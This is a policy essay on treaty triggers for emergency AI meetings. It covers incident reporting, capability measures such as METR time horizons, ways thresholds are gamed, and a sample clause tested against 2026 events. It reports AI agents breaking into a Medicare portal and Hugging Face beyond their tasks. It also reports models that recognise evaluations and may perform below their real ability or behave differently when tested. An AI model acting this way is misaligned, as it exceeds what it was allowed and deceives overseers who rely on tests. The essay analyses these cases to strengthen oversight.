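Treaties bind states, but in the Medicare case OpenAI had the records and the Australian government did not know there was anything to ask about. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers usually see a danger first and have the least reason to report it. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Some employees had reportedly known for weeks.

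Companies can also notice incidents late. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not realise its agent had broken into Hugging Face until well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. A treaty that relied only on developers' reports would have missed the first days of that incident.

In the simplest arrangement, a company would report to its own government, which would then inform the other parties. OpenAI would report to the United States government, but SB 53 reports go to California, which cannot join a treaty. The United States would have to create a federal duty to report or arrange for California to pass its reports to the federal government. A government might also hold back a report that embarrassed one of its leading companies.

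Requiring companies to notify their government and the treaty's secretariat at the same time would be safer. Victims, researchers and other governments should also be able to report, much as WHO accepts information from doctors and journalists. This would produce some duplicate reports, but missing a warning would be much worse. Companies would reasonably want to keep security details and model weights secret, but a first report doesn't need to contain them.

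Notification deadlines shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 24 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have known at least four weeks sooner. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would require a duty to monitor agents while they run. Australia also needed a contact point staffed at all hours to receive the notice, which the nuclear notification convention has required since 1986.

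### Responding before the cause is certain

Even if governments receive prompt reports of an incident, they may not know whether AI caused it. A developer sees how its model behaves, and the business using the model sees the results, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts often stop them from comparing records. The Future Society adds that investigators frequently can't establish which system was involved or how it differed from its base model. Gomez and colleagues list both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified in the case of the programmer whom an AI agent attacked.

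Other evidence lies outside the industry. Analysts used intelligence work and journalism to link the incidents in the Russian influence campaign, months or years after some of them. By then the 30-, 60- and 90-day windows at gate 4 had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. After a suspected chemical or biological plot, the police would probably have the relevant messages. In cases of psychological harm, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular person would have become ill without a chatbot.

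An escaped agent or a stolen model could spread in hours, so governments cannot always wait to find out who is responsible. They could base the first response on observable facts, such as a developer's failure to shut down its system, and assign blame later. The OPCW took years to name the air force behind attacks in Syria, but its fact-finding mission could report much sooner that someone had used chemical weapons.

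Acting on uncertain evidence would cause more false alarms, and the November outages might have been one. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A call among technical experts to compare evidence would waste a few hours if AI was not involved, whereas an emergency meeting of ministers could alarm the public and lead governments to accuse one another. A suspected AI role should therefore be enough for the call, but a meeting of ministers should require either stronger evidence or one of the three events at gate 3.

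## Jumps in AI capability as triggers

A trigger based on incidents cannot work until something has gone wrong, or nearly has. The leaders who called in September 2026 for an institution to convene states proposed a trigger based on capability but did not choose a way to measure it. There are five main candidate measures.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who holds the data | How early it could warn | How it fails |
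|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | The developer and its data centres | Before training starts | Misses better methods |
| Benchmark scores | Results on a fixed set of tests | Anyone, for public models; otherwise the developer | After training | Tests become too easy |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Testers with access to the model | Weeks after testers get access | Covers mostly software; long tasks are expensive to prepare |
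| Speed-up of AI research by AI | How much faster developers progress because AI helps | The developer | Possibly before the next model exists | Hard to separate from other causes; evidence is secret |
| Expert panel | Overall judgement of danger | Developers, unless they share it | As soon as the experts suspect something | Experts disagree or wait |

Training compute can give the earliest warning because a developer must secure the chips before training. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving even under a ceiling on compute, since data and algorithms would still get better. In 2026, for example, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to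 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A treaty that tracked only compute would probably have missed the change.

Benchmarks measure results directly, but only on the tasks they include. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. Scores also stop being informative near the top of the scale. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the test cannot show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better.

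### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons have no fixed maximum score because they measure tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It may finish them much faster, and the figure doesn't mean it can work unsupervised for 27 hours.

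METR usually takes one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it does not promise to test every important model. In mid-2026 its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it had to add longer tasks.

Longer benchmark tasks cost more because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. Governments could easily afford that, but they would have to keep paying for new tasks as models improved.

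### Measuring the speed of research, or asking experts

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models should arrive sooner, so this measure could warn of a jump before it happens. But good evidence is hard to get. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the survey. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

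An expert panel could weigh all four measures and notice a danger that none of them covered. It would still need the developers' data, and experts can misjudge the pace of change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The METR team had not expected a substantial one either. A panel could also hesitate for political reasons, as WHO's Ebola committee did in 2019.

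### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a way to combine indicators with expert judgement. In a note for the research organisation Forethought, he considers how to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to deal with many new problems.

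Under the proposal, a panel of leading experts would decide whether the intelligence explosion had begun, guided by indicators such as AI benchmarks, investment in AI and economic statistics. The United States would promise in advance to respond to such a finding by pausing frontier AI development for a month and holding an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights.

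The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, the use of resources in space and the rights of digital beings, among other subjects. They would also consider how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still have the final say.

MacAskill wants the panel to act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest, but not so early that politicians cannot see what is coming. Waiting would also let delegates use better AI systems to help them think. A declaration would turn a gradual change into a single dated event, which he thinks would make it easier for politicians and campaigners to respond.

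One objection is that AI might advance too fast for a convention to help. MacAskill replies that a jump within days or weeks seems very unlikely, and that he expects the change to take months or a few years. If governments agreed in advance, the pause could also start as soon as the panel made its declaration, before the delegates arrived. This would help with delays from travel and preparation, but not with the weeks or months the panel might need to decide.

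Another objection is that the leading country would have no reason to pause. MacAskill answers that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supply of chips or attack it. He adds that political leaders would be uneasy about an upheaval in which they could lose their positions. The leader would also stay ahead after a one-month pause if its lead were longer than a month. Finke's paper puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so the pause would use about a seventh of it even if China ignored the pause. But a convention at which the United States has the final say would be much less attractive to China, and without China the protection against theft and attack would be weak.

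A reader of the note worried that the panel might declare an explosion prematurely, because AI had passed some benchmark even though progress was not exploding. MacAskill comes closest to answering this when he says that calling the convention has no significant downside if AI develops slowly. This seems too optimistic, because developers would lose a month's work and governments would probably be harder to persuade the second time.

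One month is also very little time for so many treaties, given that experts needed almost as long to draft the two narrow Chernobyl conventions. MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions, and says the convention could be extended. The plan therefore depends heavily on work governments would have to do before the panel made any declaration.

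### Accuracy and verifiability

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, asks when governments that have agreed to limit training compute should relax the limit, but two of its criteria also apply to convening a session. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it reflects the real level of risk even when companies have money at stake in the result, and verifiable, meaning that everyone can tell without dispute when it has been met.

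Finke argues that governments usually have to give up some verifiability to get more accuracy, or the reverse. A fixed time limit rates high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because a date is not a measure of danger. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's defences against AI-assisted attacks, rates high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. Among the capability measures, a compute threshold is easier to verify but less accurate than an expert panel's judgement.

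Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Putting accuracy first makes sense for relaxing a limit, since an error could let a developer build something dangerous. Verifiability should probably count for more in calling a meeting, because an unnecessary meeting takes up only a few days of officials' time, while an argument over whether the trigger has been met could use up the time the trigger was supposed to save. MacAskill's declaration would stop an industry for a month, so it needs to be more accurate than a trigger that only starts a discussion.

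Finke also warns that governments may disagree with an expert council's view of risk. One government may worry mainly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and either may be more cautious than the council. Asking the experts narrower questions would reduce the problem. A panel could more easily agree on whether a model can break into a power company's network unaided than on whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

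### Two announcements in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny, their main figure came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

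Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

If a treaty had required governments to meet once AI doubled the speed of AI research, governments could have used the same METR report and disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, but if AI supplied only 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have sped up research by a factor of about 1.8.

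Neither government could have checked the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion.

A treaty could let inspectors see such material and publish only their findings, but the inspectors would need a right of access that the company could not limit. Governments would also have to trust the inspectors. China would probably not accept an American non-profit's word about an American company, and the United States would probably feel the same about a Chinese evaluator.

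On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis.

The announcement followed months of doubt about how fast the company's research was advancing. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic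 risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If that was the threshold Anthropic later said it had met, governments could have convened up to 118 days late under a treaty that relied on the company's declaration.

Anthropic's statement was public and dated, so other governments could easily have verified that the company made it, but they could not have confirmed that it was right. Another developer might have been just as far along and said nothing, or used its own threshold, which it had not yet met.

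A capability trigger can reasonably rely on expected progress, because it is most useful before a dangerous model exists. The oil agreement also lets its secretariat act when it can reasonably expect a shortage. But the secretariat applies a threshold that the members agreed on, whereas Anthropic applied its own threshold to itself.

As published, neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's statement could have served as an automatic trigger. Either would have been a good reason for a government to request a meeting, if a treaty had given it that right. METR's report would also have justified sending independent experts to examine the redacted evidence.

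### The cost of waiting

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate stays constant, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table applies this formula to waiting times in existing treaties.

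| Delay | Existing rule with a similar wait | Growth in horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Opening deadline, conventional forces treaty | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| 1 month | Opening deadline, OPCW Conference | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 2 months | Opening deadline, Biological Weapons Convention | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| 4 months | Longest wait after a member's request, IAEA General Conference | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
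| 6 months | Time to gather support, climate convention | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | Full interval between yearly meetings | 10 times | About 270 hours |

A treaty could use a time horizon as its threshold, and a figure published by an independent tester would be easier to verify than a developer's own announcement. The exact figure is uncertain, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

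At the November rate, an error of that size equals a little over four months of progress. Where drafters set the threshold therefore matters more than whether a session opens in 15 days or 30. If governments considered a 100-hour horizon dangerous, they could set the trigger at about 43 hours to allow for the error. They would have more false alarms but would be less likely to meet too late.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's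 internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of everything a model can do, but it is a weaker objection to using one to trigger a meeting about cyberattacks, because software tasks are closely related to that danger. A more serious problem is that METR's published horizons cover only public models. Mowshowitz notes that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A treaty would have to give testers access to unreleased models, or governments might learn about a jump only when the developer released the model.

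### When models recognise the test

Even testers with full access may not see how a model behaves in normal use if the model suspects it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

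If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can change in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took an improper shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one deliberately tempting task. The figure fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same statement lowered the figure only from 57 to 53 per cent. These are tentative results from a few days' work.

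Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

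These experiments measured how models behave, whereas most proposed thresholds concern what models can do. A capability trigger could fail if a model recognised the test and performed below its real ability. The score would stay under the threshold and governments would not meet, even if the developer had reported everything honestly.

For this reason, a treaty should treat high and low scores differently. A high score shows that a model can do a dangerous task, provided reviewers have ruled out cheating. A low score may mean only that the model did not try, so it should not be enough to cancel a meeting or lift a restriction. Governments could also count what models do outside tests as evidence. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could break into another company's systems, and a low score on a later test would not prove that they lacked that ability.

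## How triggers are gamed, and a sample clause tested on the events of 2026

A model that performs below its real ability can keep a trigger from working even if nobody intended it. Governments and companies can also deliberately keep a trigger from working. The first six abuses in the table come from existing treaties, and the last four apply to AI.

| Abuse | Case or method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
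| Calling a session to accuse a rival | Russia over Ukrainian laboratories, 2022 | False alarm |
| Calling a session to remove an official | United States at the OPCW, 2002 | Weaker independence for the staff who raise alarms |
| Calling a session to prepare an exit | Possibly Russia over conventional forces, 2007 | A pretext for leaving |
| Hiding or delaying a report | Soviet Union after Chernobyl, 1986 | Suppressed alarm |
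| Blocking a request or a vote | Opponents of the shipping rules, 2025 | Delay |
| Repeating a request until others ignore it | Russia's claim in 2023 that it could invoke Article V any number of times | Later alarms carry less weight |
| Splitting or relabelling a training run | Using several cloud companies | Suppressed alarm |
| Choosing favourable tests | Reporting only the mildest results | Suppressed alarm |
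| Redacting evidence | Withholding it as a trade secret | Suppressed alarm |
| Raising an alarm to slow a competitor | Exaggerating or staging an incident | False alarm |

Motives are disputed in several of these cases. Russia had real grievances in 2007, and the governments that postponed the shipping vote followed the rules. Drafters therefore can't rely on identifying bad faith, and have to consider how a government acting in bad faith could use each rule.

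For example, a government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could call a session, make demands that others were sure to refuse, and then cite the refusal as grounds for withdrawal. Arms treaties often let a party withdraw if it cites "extraordinary events", and Finke notes that North Korea justified leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 partly by citing an IAEA resolution.

### Staying under an AI threshold

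A limit on training compute depends on what counts as one training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a developer could divide a run into smaller jobs and send them to different cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest amount of work. The jobs have to exchange results, but not often. The parts of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The cloud companies would probably have to compare records to notice that they were all working on the same model.

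A developer can also move the work into a category that the rules don't count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways of doing this in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised data) with another 2 × 10^24. Together the two stages exceed the threshold, but neither does if officials count them separately. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training, which would cover this example, where it is 22 per cent.

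Other methods save more training compute. A developer that trains a new model with the help of an existing one may need only a tenth as much, so a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations could take 5 × 10^24. Within limits, developers can also replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute on each answer.

Companies use all these methods to save money, so a low count doesn't prove evasion. The counting rules should apply whatever the developer intended. They would also need constant revision, because better training methods keep reducing the compute required for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, governments would have to cut a threshold by two-thirds every year to keep it equally strict.

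How a company words its results can matter as much as the choice of test. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that METR believed "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but if a treaty had set its trigger at exactly 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have decided whether governments met.

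Raising false alarms over AI is still mostly hypothetical. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could deliberately cause incidents. A company that had fallen behind might do the same to get a rival's training paused. Such abuse would be hard to prove, because a competitor's report can be both self-interested and true.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even when reports are honest, most alarms can be false. The rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose one report in 100 describes a serious incident, and the officials who screen reports pass 90 per cent of the serious ones and wrongly pass 5 per cent of the rest. From 100 reports they will pass, on average, 0.9 serious ones and 4.95 others, so only about 15 per cent of alarms will be real.

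The officials judge about 95 per cent of the reports correctly, but harmless reports are so common that the small share misjudged as serious outnumbers the truly serious ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports if a second, equally accurate team also checks them independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Serious reports passed (of 10) | Harmless reports passed (of 990) | Share of alarms that are real |
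|---|---|---|---|
| One team passes the report | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Both teams pass it | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Either team passes it | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |

Requiring both teams to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the share of serious incidents missed, from 1 in 10 to 1.9 in 10. If each check takes three days and the second starts after the first, governments also wait six days instead of three. The teams could work at the same time, but then the second would have to examine all 1,000 reports instead of the 58 or so that the first passed.

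The improvement depends on the teams making different mistakes. If the second team also misjudged half the harmless reports that the first team got wrong, only about 25 per cent of alarms would be real. The teams could easily share that many mistakes if both relied on a developer's summary of its own records.

Missing a serious incident may be much worse than holding an unnecessary meeting. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments may never be able to verify that its developer has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

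Repeated requests do damage by the same arithmetic. If somebody filed another 1,000 baseless reports, the share of real alarms among reports that pass one screen would fall from 15 per cent to about 8. Officials would then attend about eleven pointless calls for each useful one, and would probably start sending their deputies.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Treaties can require a government to attach evidence to its request for a meeting, and new evidence if it asks again. This would discourage Russia's approach of treating every unanswered question as grounds for another meeting. But developers hold most of the evidence about AI, so a strict requirement would protect companies that don't disclose it.

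METR's handling of redactions suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment also described every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check it. A treaty could make important redactions a reason to send inspectors, so that withholding evidence would no longer help a company avoid attention.

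Requiring co-sponsors from different blocs would prevent an alliance from calling sessions alone. It could also have denied Russia its 2007 conference. In an AI agreement, small countries that depend on American or Chinese technology might be reluctant to co-sponsor a complaint against either power, even if they believed it.

An independent technical panel could reject weak requests before they reached ministers. WHO's experience suggests that this would reduce political influence but not remove it. Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Policy and Politics describes the process for declaring a health emergency as a balancing act between politics and science. The O'Neill Institute, also at Georgetown, calls WHO a scientific authority that is inevitably a political actor too.

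In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) compare two outbreaks that WHO faced in May 2026. A hantavirus had killed 3 of 11 known patients from a cruise ship. The Ebola outbreak in Congo had caused 80 suspected deaths among 246 suspected cases, a similar rate. WHO declared an emergency only over Ebola. Craig and colleagues write that such decisions are "not purely biomedical" and also reflect worries about the economy, politics and travel. But they also give a sound medical reason for the difference, since this hantavirus doesn't spread easily between people, while Ebola had already reached Uganda's capital. Outsiders can't tell from the outcome how much politics mattered. A panel's decision would be easier to check if the panel published its reasons for each criterion.

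If governments lose confidence in a panel, they may create another. *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes frequent criticism of the membership and reasoning of WHO's Emergency Committee, and welcomes the decision of Africa's public health agency to create its own category of continental emergency. Rival panels on AI could issue conflicting findings about the same model.

The panel's deadline also needs a default outcome for when the panel misses it. If a session can't open without a finding, members can block it by delaying the finding. If it opens automatically when the deadline passes, weak claims will get through whenever the facts are complicated. Letting weak claims through seems less harmful, provided that the first meeting has little power.

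Graduated responses make that possible. A technical call could follow if either of two teams passed a report, as in the last row of the table, while a meeting of ministers would require both teams to pass it. The call would catch 99 per cent of serious incidents. Most calls would turn out to be unnecessary, but that would do little harm. Governments may, however, settle for the lowest level because it commits them to nothing. Each extra level also gives them another threshold to argue about, so the rules should allow them to skip levels.

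A narrow agenda keeps a meeting about an escaped agent from turning into one about trade. It would not have protected Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, because the 2002 session was called to remove him. Protecting officials requires a separate rule barring emergency sessions from dismissing them. A narrow agenda can also prevent discussion of something discovered on the first day, unless the panel can add related items.

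Automatic expiry prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by neglect. But Finke points out that developers who expect a restriction to lapse can spend the time preparing to speed up afterwards. Lobbyists can also time their pressure to the expiry date. And officials may keep renewing a restriction, as they have with WHO's polio recommendations, now in their thirteenth year.

### Rewards for reporting early

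None of these safeguards helps if nobody reports the incident. The best evidence on what encourages reporting comes from public health. *Concealing Disease* analyzed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays. Policymakers had concentrated on improving surveillance, which does little if a government doesn't want to find outbreaks.

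*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied meningitis reporting in 54 African countries. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required visitors to be vaccinated, at a price many could not afford. Governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims. Over the following years, the share of the countries reporting meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year. In 1996 a WHO-led group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics, and the share then rose by about 6 percentage points a year.

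Neither policy applied to measles, and measles reporting showed no similar changes. The decline was steepest in countries outside Africa's "meningitis belt", which could more believably claim to have no cases. WHO also standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine programme began, which may explain part of the increase. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that this kind of study can't prove causation. Still, we would expect this pattern if governments weigh the consequences before they report.

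An international alarm can make those consequences worse. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that close to a quarter of states restricted trade or travel against WHO's advice during both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. In 2014, only two states had done so before WHO declared an emergency, and almost half of those that imposed restrictions did so within about two weeks of the declaration. WHO did not publicly name the governments that ignored its advice, although it could have.

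An AI agreement would create the same problem if it paused only the company that reported an incident, since competitors would gain from that company's honesty. A pause should therefore apply to every developer with a comparable model. The agreement could also reward reporting with benefits such as technical help or early access to security fixes. International aviation rules provide another precedent, since they require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. In an AI agreement, this protection should cover the act of reporting but not the conduct reported, or a careless company could escape liability by confessing quickly.

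Employees who report incidents need protection too. Some OpenAI staff reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or see only part of the evidence, and keeping their names secret makes it harder for the accused to respond. But even unconfirmed outside reports give a company less reason to hide an incident. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to unofficial sources weakened governments' reasons for hiding outbreaks, because the news was likely to come out anyway.

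### A sample clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or proposal. It assumes an independent technical panel, a secretariat, and technical contacts in each country whom other countries can reach at any hour.

> **Illustrative clause on extraordinary meetings**
>
> 1. *Incident trigger.* A developer shall notify the secretariat and all affected parties within 24 hours of discovering that its AI system has entered or attacked computer systems without permission and outside its operator's instructions, that it cannot shut the system down, or that somebody has stolen the system's weights. Victims, testers and employees may also notify. Technical contacts shall hold a call within 24 hours of the first notification. If the panel finds within 72 hours of that notification that the same fault could cause serious harm in several countries, officials of all parties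 shall meet within seven days of the finding.
> 2. *Capability trigger.* Officials of all parties shall meet within 15 days if a developer, the panel or an accredited tester estimates that AI has made a developer's research at least 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, or that any model, released or not, has a time horizon of at least 40 hours on the agreed software tasks. A low score does not cancel a meeting.
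> 3. *Request trigger.* Any party may request a meeting of officials by submitting evidence. The meeting shall open within ten days unless the panel finds within 72 hours that the evidence does not support the claim. A repeated request must contain new evidence.
> 4. *Limits.* A meeting shall discuss only the matter that triggered it and related matters that the panel adds. It may not dismiss officials. Any restriction it adopts shall apply to all developers of comparable models and lapse after 30 days unless the parties confirm it. Developers may withhold evidence from the public but not from the panel. No party may penalise anyone for notifying in good faith.

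Both thresholds in the capability trigger are deliberately low, to leave room for error. A research speedup of 1.5 times is less than a doubling, and 40 hours is less than the 100 hours that governments might consider dangerous.

### The clause applied to 2026

The test assumes that the clause was in force throughout 2026 and bound every country involved, including the United States. The test favors the clause because the thresholds were easy to choose with the events already known.

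| Event | Would it have fired? | When | On whose evidence | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal, June | Yes, a technical call | By 14 August | OpenAI's | Yes, but 56 days after the breach |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Yes, a call and probably a meeting | Within days of discovery | Hugging Face's, then OpenAI's | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project in a British test, July | Yes, a call | Within two days of discovery | The testers' | Yes, as a near miss |
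| Anthropic privately estimates that AI has almost doubled its research speed, August | Yes, a meeting | By mid-September | Anthropic's | Probably |
| Flaws in PHP, October | No | n/a | n/a | Yes |
| METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, 5 November | Yes, a meeting | By 20 November | METR's | Yes, if governments had not already met |
| American technology outages, November | Only if a party asked | By 27 November, for a request on the 17th | Nobody had evidence of an AI attack | No, a false alarm |
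| METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, 20 November | No | n/a | METR's | Uncertain |

The clause would have helped most in August. Once OpenAI had notified Australia of the Medicare breach, the panel could have compared it with the Hugging Face break-in and seen that the company's agents had left their tasks more than once. Officials would then have met by 23 August, a month before the Security Council briefing. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and the panel would have needed similar access within its 72 hours.

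The notification rule, however worded, could not have exposed the Medicare breach before OpenAI noticed it. A duty to monitor agents continuously might have, but that duty belongs among the agreement's permanent obligations.

The capability trigger also relies too much on developers' candour. Anthropic's August estimate would have set it off because the company wrote down a figure close to 2 without a treaty threshold in mind. If a developer knew that a figure of 1.5 would trigger a meeting of officials from every country, it could find reasons to write 1.4, or stop making estimates. The weak staff survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February report shows how freely a company can choose what to measure. The panel could make its own estimate, but METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce one.

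The 40-hour test has a similar gap. METR's published horizons cover public models, so an unreleased model may already have passed 40 hours by November. At the rate METR reported, public models would reach that level in late January 2027.

If a government had blamed the November outages on a rival's AI, the request trigger would probably have failed as well. The panel might have been unable to rule out the claim within 72 hours, while engineers were still looking for the causes, so the meeting would have opened by default. Officials would have wasted a few days, and the accused government would have had reason to be annoyed. Reversing the default would have prevented this, but also let a slow or divided panel block a genuine warning.

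The words "outside its operator's instructions" also exclude attacks in which the AI does what its users want, as when state-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage. Otherwise the clause would require a call every time a criminal used AI to break into a computer, and officials would soon stop paying attention. But the exclusion means that a victim of such an attack has to use the request trigger and provide evidence, which a foreign government may be hiding.

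The largest assumption is that all the relevant countries would accept the clause. Barnett expects some governments may refuse inspectors access to military data centres, so the panel could not verify a training run or a research speed-up there. The United States, which has warned against "global governance" of AI, might refuse to join at all. Without American participation, Australia could still have used the clause to demand a meeting about the Medicare breach, but the panel might have had no right to see OpenAI's records.
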